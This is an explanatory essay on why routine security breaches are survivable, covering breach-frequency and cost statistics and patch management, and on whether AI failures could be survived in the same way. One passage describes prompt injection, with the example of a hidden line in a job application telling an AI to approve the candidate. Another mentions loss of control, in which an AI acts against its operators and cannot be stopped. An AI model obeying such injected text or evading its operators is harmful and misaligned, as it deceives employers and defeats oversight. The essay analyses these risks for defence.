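# Why Routine Security Breaches Are Survivable, and Whether AI Failures Would Be

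## Why known security weaknesses are tolerated

Computer security, the work of keeping information and machines under the control of the people entitled to them, routinely fails. Security staff call any event that compromises a system's security an incident, and call it a breach only if they confirm that data reached someone unauthorised. Firms usually stay in business after either one.

The theft of a payment card number is an ordinary case. A thief copies the number from a shop's database, tries it on a small purchase to see whether anyone reacts, and then makes more purchases. The bank's fraud software flags the pattern, or the customer notices an unfamiliar merchant on a statement and calls the bank. The bank cancels the number, sends a new card, investigates the disputed charges and removes them from the bill. The thief may well keep the goods. The customer loses about an hour and has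 to update any automatic payments that used the old number. The CFPB's *Watch accounts closely when card data is hacked* explains most of these steps to American consumers. Under US rules, credit card holders bear none of the loss when the thief took only the number, but debit card holders have less protection.

The theft succeeded but did the customer very little lasting harm. The cost fell on a bank or a merchant that expects such costs. In *Retroactive Security*, Butler Lampson (2013) generalises from such cases, arguing that the financial system is secure mainly because people can undo almost any transaction.

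This case was favourable, though, because somebody noticed the fraud in time to act. The bank could make the stolen number worthless by issuing another, a clerk could reverse the charge in the ledger, and a solvent institution backed the account. A hospital that leaks a patient's psychiatric notes cannot undo the disclosure in the same way. It is an open question how much of the general tolerance for weak computer security depends on arrangements like the bank's, and whether anything comparable exists for failures of AI systems.

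### Where the weaknesses come from

More care would reduce the number of flaws in software, but nobody expects it to eliminate them. Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), describes secure systems as "complicated, hence imperfect". Ordinary users put a program into only a tiny share of its possible states, so a product with many happy customers can contain many bugs that none of them will ever encounter. Attackers look for the states that ordinary users never reach. Testers can't check them all, since even forty independent on-off settings give about a trillion combinations. The computer scientist Fred Schneider listed design and implementation flaws among the conditions that a trustworthy system must withstand, and called them "inevitable" (Schneider, 2007).

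Even perfect code would not prevent mistakes by the people who create accounts, issue passwords and decide who may read which file. When a permission is too strict, the person it blocks soon complains, but nobody notices one that is too loose until an audit or an attack. Permissions are therefore likely to become looser over the years.

In Lampson's account, the main reason for weak security is that people do not buy strong security, and bugs and bad settings are secondary. Strong security means fewer features, more time and less convenience, and buyers judge from experience how little of it they need. A bank's safe deposit box, for example, will resist a determined burglar, but people use it only for the few things they seldom need and could hardly replace. A bank could presumably make card fraud very rare by asking customers to visit a branch before each purchase, but few customers would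 accept that.

A "known weakness" can be a particular flaw that someone has found, listed and left unfixed for now, or one of the undiscovered flaws that a system of this size is known to contain. Anyone who runs a large system tolerates both kinds.

### Bounded attackers and residual risk

No defence stops every attacker, so defenders choose which ones to defend against. In bounded-attacker practice, they assume a certain level of skill, money and motive, and accept that stronger or luckier attackers will sometimes get in. Erik Poll teaches the commercial version to his students at Radboud University in *Attacking smartcards*. He says that smartcards are not fully secure, and that the question is whether an attack costs the attacker more than it could earn.

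Security evaluators formally judge products against a specified strength of attacker. Lecturers at TU Graz (2024) explain that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, a product counts as secure when it resists an attacker of a stated "attack potential". The scale runs from no rating through basic, enhanced-basic and moderate to high. The EU Cybersecurity Act uses a coarser scale, on which a "substantial" certificate covers attackers with limited skills and resources and a "high" certificate covers attackers with significant skills and resources. *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), an ETSI technical specification, adopts these definitions.

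The draft European guidance *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (ENISA, 2025) describes how evaluators score the difficulty of an attack. They award points for the time, expertise and equipment the attack takes, and for how much knowledge of the product and access to it the attacker needs. They score the attack once for working it out and once for repeating it on another card, then add the two scores. For the repeat, they assume the worst case, in which the first attacker has written down every step and shared the script. If the first attacker has extracted a master key common to all the cards, evaluators can score the repeat at zero, because anyone with the script also has the key.

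Security specialists now apply the same method to AI. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A report by the research organisation RAND grades possible thieves from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation states and sets out five security levels. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes the lowest level as holding off amateurs and the highest as surviving an attack by a nation state that has made you its priority target. RAND's researchers later built a matching scale for research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explicitly presents the framework as conditional, so a developer can look up what it would probably take to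 stop a given attacker but has to decide for itself which attackers to stop.

The bound can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Poll warns that attackers may easily break a ten-year-old card today. Bruce Schneier observes, in blog entries tagged "computer security", that AI systems are getting better at finding and patching flaws in code. Attackers with modest skills may therefore become more capable, and so may defenders.

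Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place. It includes the risk from attackers too capable for those defences, from weaker attackers who get lucky, and from flaws and loose permissions that nobody noticed. The *residual risk* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives nearly this definition and also a wider one, the risk left after all "risk responses". The difference matters for insurance, which is a risk response that can reduce a firm's potential losses but doesn't change the chance of a break-in.

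### Prevention and recovery

Prevention makes failures fewer. Recovery makes their consequences smaller. Lampson's rule for weighing the two is short: practical security balances the cost of protection against the risk of loss, and he defines that risk as the probability of a loss multiplied by the cost of recovering from it,

risk = *p* × *c*.

Prevention lowers *p*, the chance of a loss, and recovery lowers *c*, its cost. In a hypothetical case, a loss costs 1,000 to put right and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 10 a year, so a lock that costs 50 a year isn't worth buying even if it never fails, and leaving the flaw open is sensible. If the same loss could not be reversed and cost the victim 100,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 a year. The lock would then be worth buying and leaving the flaw open would be foolish, even though the flaw and the attacker were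 the same.

This formula doesn't specify who bears the cost *c*, so a firm that can push the loss onto its customers may apply it honestly and still get an answer its customers would reject. Also, *c* is the cost of recovering, so it is undefined for irreversible harm, which no later repair or payment can undo. In that case, someone has to substitute another number or decide by other means.

A defence has to hold only for as long as recovery takes, so fast recovery also reduces how strong it needs to be. The ENISA guidance compares two smartcards. One holds only its own individual keys, which the operator deactivates within days of hearing that the card is missing, so an attack that takes a week to extract them is of no practical use. The other card holds keys that the whole system shares. Those keys remain useful for fraud after the operator has blocked the lost card, so an attack may be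 worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general cut-off, the guidance suggests something like three to five years, roughly the time after which issuers replace a generation of cards.

Lampson lists five defensive strategies: isolate a system from everybody, exclude the bad actors, let them in but restrict what they can damage, recover by undoing the damage, and punish them. He notes in passing that recovery does a lot for integrity (data being right) and availability (data being there when you want it) but nothing for secrecy, and this limit matters a great deal. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't make a stranger forget what he has read. When a card number is stolen, the bank can't make it secret again. It can still protect the customer by making the number useless, but only because a card number has no value apart from the account it opens.

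A recovery mechanism is anything that limits, repairs or compensates for a loss after a defence has failed. Most recovery depends on four of these mechanisms.

- Patching restores the defence: a developer changes the software to remove a known weakness, so that the same attack does not work again.
- Incident response restores the operation: staff stop the intrusion from spreading, which is containment, and then return systems and data to a trusted working state, usually from backups.
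- Insurance restores the balance sheet: a company that has collected premiums from many firms pays much of the bill of the one that suffers the loss.
- Legal redress restores the victim, as far as money or a court order can: the law obliges whoever answers for the failure to compensate the people it hurt.

None of these measures can replace the others. An insurance payout doesn't fix the software vulnerability, and patching it doesn't give anything back to the people whose records are already for sale. Customers may recover nothing even when the firm has repaired its defences, restored its servers and recouped its own losses.

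### Three claims about tolerance

People who argue that security failures are survivable, and conclude from this that AI failures will or will not be, tend to treat three independent claims as one.

The causal claim is that firms, software buyers and governments keep to bounded-attacker practice because losses are recoverable. Lampson holds something close to this, that people buy little security because there has been little damage. But damage can stay small for reasons other than repair. Fear of prison may deter most burglars, which is how Lampson himself explains weak front-door locks, and some attackers gain nothing by wrecking what they break into. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician, thinks the world gets by well enough with poor security, and Zoellner asks in *What can we learn from insecure domains?* why such systems "basically work fine". Both start from the same observation, which has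 several possible explanations. Comparing settings where losses are easier or harder to recover would help tell them apart. If the causal claim is right, people should guard irreversible payments more tightly than reversible ones, and a sector that loses its insurance or backups should start spending on prevention. If neither happens, something else explains why the practice persists.

The justifying claim is that tolerating known weaknesses is acceptable only because the losses are recoverable. A survey of what firms do cannot establish this, since firms do many things they should not. A hospital, for example, may leave a flaw open because its patients bear the harm and seldom sue, which would explain its conduct without excusing it. The claim would be false if people could reasonably run even one risk of irreparable harm, perhaps because the chance is minute or because those exposed have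 agreed to it. Breaches that are wrong even though their losses are recoverable on paper would show only that recoverability is not sufficient. The relevant evidence is who bears the loss, how fully the recovery mechanisms make up for it, and whether the people exposed had any say.

Failures of AI systems might or might not stay within the limits that make ordinary breaches survivable, but some of them resemble familiar security problems. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a line in a job application telling the system to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent the older attack by building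 the query so that the database never treats the typed text as a command. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so he expects that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, which "will remain a residual risk". He advises developers to make attacks less likely and to restrict what the system can do when one succeeds, and he adds that a use which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. This is the usual practice against attackers with limited means, but patching is much less effective here, so the other protections matter more.

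Other AI failures resemble the shared master key. A developer whose weights leak cannot cancel them and issue new ones, because the copy runs without the developer's help. A more distant possibility is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. That failure may also affect the people and machines needed for recovery. A single verdict on all AI failures is unlikely to be useful. The useful evidence is specific to each kind of failure: records of incidents and how they ended, drills in which operators try to halt a system and restore what it touched, the time a correction takes to reach every running copy, and the number of customers a single faulty model would affect at once.

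A security manager deciding whether a listed flaw can wait until next quarter needs to know whether her own backups and contracts would reduce the losses from a breach. An insurer needs to know whether past losses are a guide to future ones, and whether one event could make all its customers claim together. The justifying claim matters most to a regulator, because a regulator can shift losses back onto whoever chose to run the risk. The transfer claim matters most to an AI developer about to release a model with a known weakness. If the developer is also releasing the weights, it has to settle that claim first, because it can't recall them afterward.

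## Measuring how often breaches happen and what they cost

Lampson's formula multiplies the chance of a loss by the cost of recovering from it. A manager using it needs a number for each, as well as some idea of how much worse a bad loss can be than an ordinary one. The published counts are good enough to establish that breaches are routine. It is harder to establish that firms can usually bear the losses, because the best-known cost figures are averages, which are very little help in estimating the few losses that could close a business.

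### Counting breaches

The largest public collection of cases is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. For the period from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, its analysts examined more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, with victims in 145 countries. That is about 60 confirmed breaches a day, counting only cases the contributors knew about.

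Nobody can calculate a firm's chance of a breach from this count, because nobody knows how many firms the contributors were observing. If Verizon signed up another large forensics company next year, the count would rise even if attackers' behavior didn't change. Verizon describes its data as a sample of convenience. It quotes a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but that covers only random sampling error, not the bias towards breaches that somebody noticed and reported.

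Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, was present in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's dataset. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns readers not to take this as a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The dataset includes a case only if the attack succeeded, someone detected it, a contributor had access to it and the record met Verizon's quality rules.

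The ratio of breaches to incidents is no more reliable. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists 3,809 incidents in finance and insurance, of which 1,300 (34%) were breaches, and 1,302 incidents in education, of which 1,252 (96%) were breaches. Attackers are unlikely to get data that much more often in education, so contributors probably hear about different kinds of events in the two sectors. Verizon also requires less detail to include a confirmed breach than to include most other incidents, which raises the ratio in every sector.

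The best available source for the rate of incidents per firm is the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), produced by the research firm Cyentia Institute and sponsored by the American government's cybersecurity agency. The study draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents and fits a statistical model to the number each organisation had in successive twelve-month windows. It estimates that a typical organisation's chance of at least one significant incident in the coming year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The latest estimates by sector range from about 4% for entertainment to about 11% for manufacturing.

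The denominator is again the weak point. The analysts don't know how many organisations exist in the world, so they divided by the number in their database, which includes only organisations that have had an incident. Cyentia Institute therefore treats the result as an upper bound, which it argues a cautious planner should prefer. Claims Journal (2020) reported an earlier Cyentia analysis that put the yearly chance of a breach at about 2% for small and mid-sized companies and about 50% for the 250 American firms with the highest revenue.

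A firm with a 9.3% chance of a breach each year has a 62% chance of at least one breach over ten years, and a firm with a 2% yearly chance has an 18% chance, if each year is independent of the last. The years probably aren't independent, since a firm with poor controls is likely to have repeated trouble. Even the lower rate would produce 20,000 breaches a year in a country with a million firms, so breaches can fairly be called routine for the economy as a whole and for very large companies. For a small firm, a breach is more like a house fire, which is unlikely in a given year but which every owner should plan for.

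The trend in the number of incidents is less certain than the number itself. Cyentia counts about 3,000 newly reported incidents a quarter in 2024, up from about 450 in 2008, but over the same years governments passed laws requiring firms to disclose them. The increase therefore reflects both more attacks and more disclosure.

### What an average breach costs

The most quoted cost figure comes from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. The 2026 edition reports a worldwide average of $4.99 million per breach, based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

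IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains how its researchers estimate the cost of a breach. They interview executives, finance staff and technicians who know about the breach, about six people at each organisation. They ask about the cost of four activities: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people and regulators, responding afterwards (helping victims and paying lawyers and fines), and coping with lost business. Respondents mark each cost on a number line instead of stating a figure, which protects confidentiality and persuades more organisations to take part. Respondents estimate indirect costs separately. The researchers then add up the categories and take the average.

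The $4.99 million is thus an average of informed guesses. Organisations can take forensics costs from an invoice, but to estimate lost business they have to guess how many customers would have stayed without the breach. The sample is not random, and IBM cautions that no margin of error applies. IBM also believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. Different organisations take part each year, so the 12% rise over the previous edition may partly reflect the change in participants. IBM also defines a breach more broadly than Verizon does, including events that only potentially put data at risk.

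The study's size limits matter more than any of this for judging survivability. The researchers exclude very small and very large breaches before calculating the average. The 2025 edition covers breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and the 2026 edition has nearly the same upper limit, about 115,000. A theft of 50 million customer records falls far outside that range, and IBM tells readers not to multiply its cost per record to estimate the cost of breaches that large. The $5 million average is a reasonable rough guide to what a mid-sized breach costs a fairly well-run organisation, but not to what the worst breaches cost.

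ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the overall average cost of a breach as $6 million, and the average a year earlier as $4.99 million. Both statements are wrong. IBM's press release gives $6 million as the average for AI-enabled breaches only, mostly deepfake impersonation and malware built with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026) correctly reports that these breaches cost about $1 million extra. But IBM's own web page for the study, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), gives the $6 million figure for model inversion, a much narrower kind of attack that reconstructs an AI model's training data from its outputs. Perhaps both averages round to the same number. Until IBM clarifies this, the figure is too uncertain to support much.

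### The few very large losses

Breach losses are heavy-tailed: a few extreme events account for much of the total damage. An invented example shows what this does to the usual statistics. Suppose that losses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve. Let the median *m* be $0.5 million and the standard deviation *σ* of the logarithm be 2. Moving one standard deviation up the curve then multiplies the loss by *e*², or about 7.4. The standard formulas give

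mean = *m* × *e*^(*σ*²/2) = 0.5 × 7.39 ≈ $3.7 million

99th percentile = *m* × *e*^(2.326*σ*) = 0.5 × 104.9 ≈ $52 million.

The typical victim loses half a million dollars, but the mean loss is $3.7 million, and one victim in a hundred loses more than a hundred times the typical amount. About 84% of losses are smaller than the mean. The costliest 1% account for 37% of all the money lost, while the smaller half account for about 2%. Discarding the costliest 5% of cases would lower the mean to $1.4 million. IBM excludes breaches by number of records and removes small ones too, so the effect on its average isn't the same, but leaving out the largest breaches could still make that average too low.

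In this example, about one loss in 15 would ruin a firm that could absorb at most $10 million. If *σ* were 1, only about one loss in 700 would, even though the median would still be $0.5 million. With the original *σ* and a 10% chance of an incident each year, the firm has about a 0.7% yearly chance of ruin, or 6.5% over a decade. A smaller competitor that could absorb only $1 million would fail in 36% of incidents.

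Real losses look much like those in the first world, but somewhat worse. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers American cyber-insurance claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025, about 38,000 of which have recorded losses. To approximate the full loss, the analysts added back the deductible, which the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Half of the claims came to more than $83,000, a tenth to more than $920,000, and one in forty to more than $5 million. The analysts refused to publish the mean because they feared people would quote it on its own, and disclosed only that it has seven figures.

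The published percentiles allow a rough check. On a lognormal curve, they imply a *σ* between about 1.9 and 2.1, close to the invented value, and a mean of only $0.5 million to $0.75 million. The actual mean is at least $1 million, so the largest claims must be bigger than a lognormal curve fitted to the rest would predict. Cyentia Institute's figures for 2015 to 2024 suggest the same. Their median and 95th percentile imply a lognormal mean of about $11 million, but the actual mean is $14 million.

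| Source of losses | Median | Mean | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lognormal example | $500,000 | $3.7 million | 5% above $13 million |
| Verizon, insurance claims | $83,000 | at least $1 million | 2.5% above $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute, public records | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million |

The medians in the two real datasets differ sevenfold because the researchers used different sources. Insurers see small claims that never make the news. Cyentia relies on lawsuits, company filings and other public records, and most of the incidents in its database have no loss figure. Journalists tend to cover the largest breaches, so when Cyentia's analysts used a service that gathers incidents from media coverage, the median loss for 2024 was $28.5 million, against $950,000 for the same year in their main data. Cyentia's headline figure for the typical loss, almost $3 million,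 is the 2024 end of a fitted trend line rather than that year's observed median. Anyone who quotes "the typical cost of a breach" should therefore say which incidents the figure covers and how it was calculated.

The two studies disagree widely on how often a loss could close the firm. Cyentia puts the median loss at 0.65% of the victim's annual revenue, which almost any firm could pay. But it also finds that the top 5% of losses exceed a full year's revenue, and few firms could survive that without outside money. By contrast, hardly any loss in Verizon's claims is potentially fatal. Businesses with revenue below $25 million lost more than 7% of revenue in the worst 2.5% of cases, and larger businesses lost less than 2% even in their worst 2.5%.

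The two samples are skewed in opposite directions. Losses larger than a year's revenue make up one in 20 recorded losses but probably a much smaller share of all incidents, because they are far more likely than small losses to leave a public record with a dollar amount. Insurers record only what the policy covers, up to its limit. The true figures for an ordinary incident are presumably in between and nearer to Verizon's, but neither study reports how many victims later closed, which would be more useful to know. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, since a grocer with a 3% profit margin would need more than two years of profit to cover a loss of 7% of revenue.

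The extreme losses also differ in kind from the ordinary ones. NetDiligence, which helps firms prepare for and respond to incidents, studied 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Large companies made only 2% of the claims but bore over half the cost (Carrier Management, 2025). In Verizon's claims, incidents that spread through flawed or malicious software from a supplier were also about 2% of the total. Their median loss was roughly $253,000, three times the overall median, and the worst 2.5% exceeded $100 million. Those largest losses are understated, because the insurers stopped counting at the policy limit.

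Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that had hit several organisations at once. The median cost was $90 million, according to the study's summary page, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*. Groups with ties to a state were behind one in five of these events but 58% of the recorded losses, more than $10 billion. This is awkward for bounded-attacker practice, because a firm that decides not to defend against nation states leaves out the attackers it is least likely to meet but who may well cost it the most. The study selected the 50 events for their size, so the 58% doesn't apply to incidents in general.

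The largest losses can also shrink. Cyentia estimates that in retail, the loss exceeded by only a tenth of incidents fell from $147 million in 2008 to $6 million in 2024, while most other sectors saw no such drop. Its analysts suspect that stricter rules for handling card data and the introduction of chip-and-PIN cards left thieves with less to steal at once. They haven't tested this, but it fits the card fraud case, in which a stolen number was worth little once the bank could react. If they are right, retail losses became bounded because people limited what thieves could gain from a single break-in.

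### Share prices and economy-wide totals

The costs that managers report leave out whatever they haven't yet noticed, such as customers who will drift away over the next two years. For listed companies, share prices offer a way round this, since investors try to price future losses as soon as they hear the news. In an event study, a researcher first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculates the abnormal return over a few days around the announcement:

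abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ),

where *R* is the return on the company's shares, *R*ₘ is the return on the market, and *α* and *β* describe their usual relationship. If a company worth $20 billion falls by 2% over three days in which the market's movement would have predicted a fall of 1%, the abnormal return is −1% and investors have marked the company down by $200 million.

A short window misses price changes if the news leaked early or investors were slow to react, while a long one picks up profit warnings and other events unrelated to the breach. The method also works only for companies with traded shares, whereas small and medium-sized firms made 98% of the claims in NetDiligence's study. A modest fall in share prices would be evidence that the owners of large companies can absorb the losses from most breaches. It wouldn't show whether a private clinic or a family-owned manufacturer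 could survive one, and it wouldn't measure harm to customers, except for harm that investors expect the company to pay for.

Estimates for the whole economy are even less reliable. Total losses are the number of incidents times the mean loss, because the total has to include the extreme losses. Cyentia's figures of 3,000 incidents a quarter and a mean loss of $14 million give about $168 billion a year, or 0.15% of a world output of roughly $110 trillion. Mistakenly using the median loss of $603,000 would give $7 billion.

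The $168 billion estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It may be far too high because the average loss comes from the minority of incidents with a known loss, which are probably costlier than the rest. It may also be too low because the count omits incidents that never became public. A single event can noticeably change the average. The 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which Verizon puts at £1.9 billion, would alone add about £158,000 to the average of 12,000 incidents. The sum of victims' losses also differs from lost output, because when a customer leaves a breached shop for a rival, the shop loses a sale but the economy may lose nothing.

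Even if the estimate were ten times too low, breaches would cost about 1.5% of world output, a large sum but one that economies could bear year after year. But this conclusion applies to years like the recent ones. Because losses are so uneven, a decade of bearable totals is only weak evidence of how bad the worst year could be.

### What the figures leave out

These datasets include only breaches that someone discovered. Verizon acknowledges that many victims never report their breaches and that many others don't yet know they have had one. If a spy copies a firm's designs without being noticed, the theft may never be counted, and the firm may blame its later loss of sales on competition.

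Loss figures for recent incidents are also incomplete. About 60% of the 2025 claims in Verizon's insurance study were still open when analysts examined them, and lawsuits can take years. Payments to outsiders, such as legal settlements and regulators' fines, made up 11% of known losses for 2023 incidents and 4% for 2024 incidents. Verizon attributes much of that drop to unfinished cases.

The larger omission is the harm to everyone outside the company. IBM counts the credit monitoring that a company buys for its customers, but not the time they spend dealing with their banks. In Verizon's data, payments for external liability appear in only 6.4% of claims, with a median of about $22,000. That could mean that customers seldom suffer much, but it could equally mean that they suffer and seldom collect. The company's accounts look the same in both cases, so a low cost to the company is poor evidence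 that the total harm was small.

Some harms from breaches are never given a dollar value. Suppose a thief posts the therapy notes of a small clinic's patients online and none of them sues. The clinic pays investigators to find out what happened and files an insurance claim. In Verizon's study, the median cost of such incident response was about $25,000, so this breach would appear in the statistics as a cheap one.

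## Patching software and correcting AI models

After a theft like the one at the clinic, the obvious first step is to patch the vulnerability the thief used. This makes another loss less likely, though it doesn't undo the harm already done. How much it helps depends largely on how quickly defenders apply the patch, because attackers read the same announcements they do.

### From discovery to a verified fix

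CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, breaks the process into phases. Suppose a researcher finds that a popular file-sharing program lets strangers read private files. She reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the program, or to a coordinator if the company doesn't answer. An analyst at the company confirms the flaw and decides how urgent it is compared with the others in the queue. Developers then write and test a fix. The company announces the flaw and the fix together, and customers install the fix.

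During this process, the flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports more than 351,000 registered CVEs.

The report is private because, until a fix exists, publicity mostly helps attackers. But a company could use the secrecy to delay the fix, so researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish anyway. Official advice on handling these reports is still developing. CPO Magazine describes a government information sheet that advises organisations to publish a disclosure policy and set the scope of permitted testing. The sheet also explains how they can use outside intermediaries.

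Once a company releases a patch, its customers need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old version of the program with the new one, see what the developers changed and work out what was wrong. Customers who haven't yet installed the patch are therefore in more danger on the day after its release than on the day before.

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) defines the customer's part of the job as identifying, prioritising, acquiring and installing patches, then verifying the installation. Verification is easy to skip, but a server may have downloaded a patch and still run the old code until someone restarts it, and a laptop left in a drawer for a month has missed every update released in that time.

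### Choosing what to patch first

A large organisation can't install every patch at once, since each one needs testing and many require a restart. For years, organisations usually prioritised patches by CVSS score, which rates how severe a flaw could be in general, from 0 to 10. A manager can't tell from the score whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether the affected machine is a public web server or a printer in a locked room.

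CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has kept a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since 2021. It adds a flaw when there is evidence that attackers have used it. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a binding directive that requires federal civilian agencies to ask four questions about each flaw: whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain.

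The agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether somebody has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The previous rules allowed 14 days, according to an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*. CISA examined one large agency and found that 1% of its weaknesses had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, which might be years away.

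The directive thus makes it official policy to tolerate known weaknesses. This is reasonable only if agencies keep monitoring the flaws they defer, because a flaw can become urgent the day attackers start using it. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

The list also lags behind attacks, because a flaw is added only after someone has been attacked through it. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that attackers had used 29% of the KEV flaws in 2025 before the public knew about them. Organisations can guess which flaws will be listed and fix them early, but few do so consistently. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses patching records from customers of the security company Qualys, counting each flaw on each machine as one instance. In 2025, these organisations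 had fixed 12.1% of the KEV-related instances before CISA listed the flaw.

Older entries on the list matter less. Munera reports that Verizon's analysts found the likelihood of seeing renewed attacks on a listed flaw roughly halves by 30 days, again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. Managers with limited time should therefore probably start with the newest entries.

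### How long patching takes

Three figures from the 2026 edition of Verizon's breach report are widely quoted together, but they don't describe the same population.

In 31% of the breaches in Verizon's collection, the attacker got in by exploiting a software weakness, up from 20% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* labels the corresponding chart "known initial access vectors", so the percentage is presumably based only on breaches in which investigators established how the attacker got in. Stolen credentials, which had always been the most common way in, fell to 13%. Like the ransomware share, the 31% describes only victims, so it isn't the chance that an unpatched machine will lead to a breach.

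The second is that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the weaknesses on the KEV list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. This covers about 13,000 organisations, most of which had presumably not suffered a breach. The figure probably reflects scan results more than managers' recollections, because Qualys and Tenable both supplied Verizon with patching data, although Help Net Security describes the organisations as "polled". The rate for weaknesses not on the list may well be lower, because organisations have the most reason to fix the listed ones.

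The third is that the median time to a full patch rose from 32 to 43 days. The Center for Internet Security mistakenly calls this a mean in *Security Stagflation*. If organisations completely fixed only 26% of the listed weaknesses, the typical one had no completion date. The 43 days therefore almost certainly covers only the weaknesses that organisations finished fixing, which makes them look faster at patching than they were.

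Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure, unchanged from the year before. Both medians may be right. If a firm patches 190 of its 200 affected machines in the first two weeks and the last ten in the seventh week, the typical machine is vulnerable for a few days, but the firm takes more than 43 days to finish. The longer median matters more when an attacker needs only one way in, because any of the last ten machines could provide it until they are patched.

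The decline from 38% to 26% probably reflects a larger workload rather than negligence. The median organisation had about 50% more KEV weaknesses to patch than the year before. For every 100 it faced in the earlier year, it would have fixed 38. A year later it would have faced 150 and, at the new rate, fixed 39. This is only a rough check, because it mixes a median with an overall rate, but it suggests that organisations did about as much patching as before. Abbasi's data also show a growing workload. KEV-related instances rose by 78% in a year to 527 million, and 35% of them were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% seemed to have no prospect of being closed.

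According to Abbasi, Verizon's analysts suggest that this could be an early measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what any process can achieve while people have to triage, schedule and approve each change. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the numbers have changed little despite three years of new tools and government pressure.

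### The exposure window

The delay matters from the moment attackers can use the flaw. If both clocks start on the day of the announcement,

exposure = day of patch − day of first exploitation.

If attackers start on day 5 and the firm finishes patching on day 43, it is exposed for 38 days. With the previous year's median of 32 days, it would have been exposed for 27. The time to patch rose by 34%, but the exposure in this example rose by 41%, because the five safe days at the start stayed the same. A firm that met CISA's three-day deadline would not have been exposed at all.

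Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of finding and breaking into a particular unpatched server on any given day. The chance of a break-in over 38 days is then 1 − 0.98³⁸, or about 54%, compared with 42% over 27 days. The real daily chance varies enormously and is probably far lower for most machines.

However, fast patching can't shorten the exposure that comes before a flaw is announced. If attackers had been using the flaw for ten days before anybody announced it, even a firm that patched within the hour would have been exposed for ten days, and the one that finished on day 43 would have been exposed for 53.

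A firm also depends on others to patch their software. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier. Suppliers are slow to fix even problems that need no new software. Help Net Security reports that only 23% of them fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts, and that they took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions.

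### What a patch leaves behind

Suppose that an intruder enters the firm's server on day 5, creates an account for himself and copies the customer database on day 6. On day 43 the firm installs the patch. This stops anyone else from getting in the same way, but the intruder can still use his account. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports CISA's warning to agencies that a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside. This is why the directive requires a check for intruders in the most urgent cases. Otherwise, a manager could mark the weakness as closed without knowing that an intruder still had access.

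A patch does not make a copied database secret again. Patching is therefore a good reason to tolerate a weakness that nobody has used yet, but not one that has already exposed something secret.

### When the repair causes the failure

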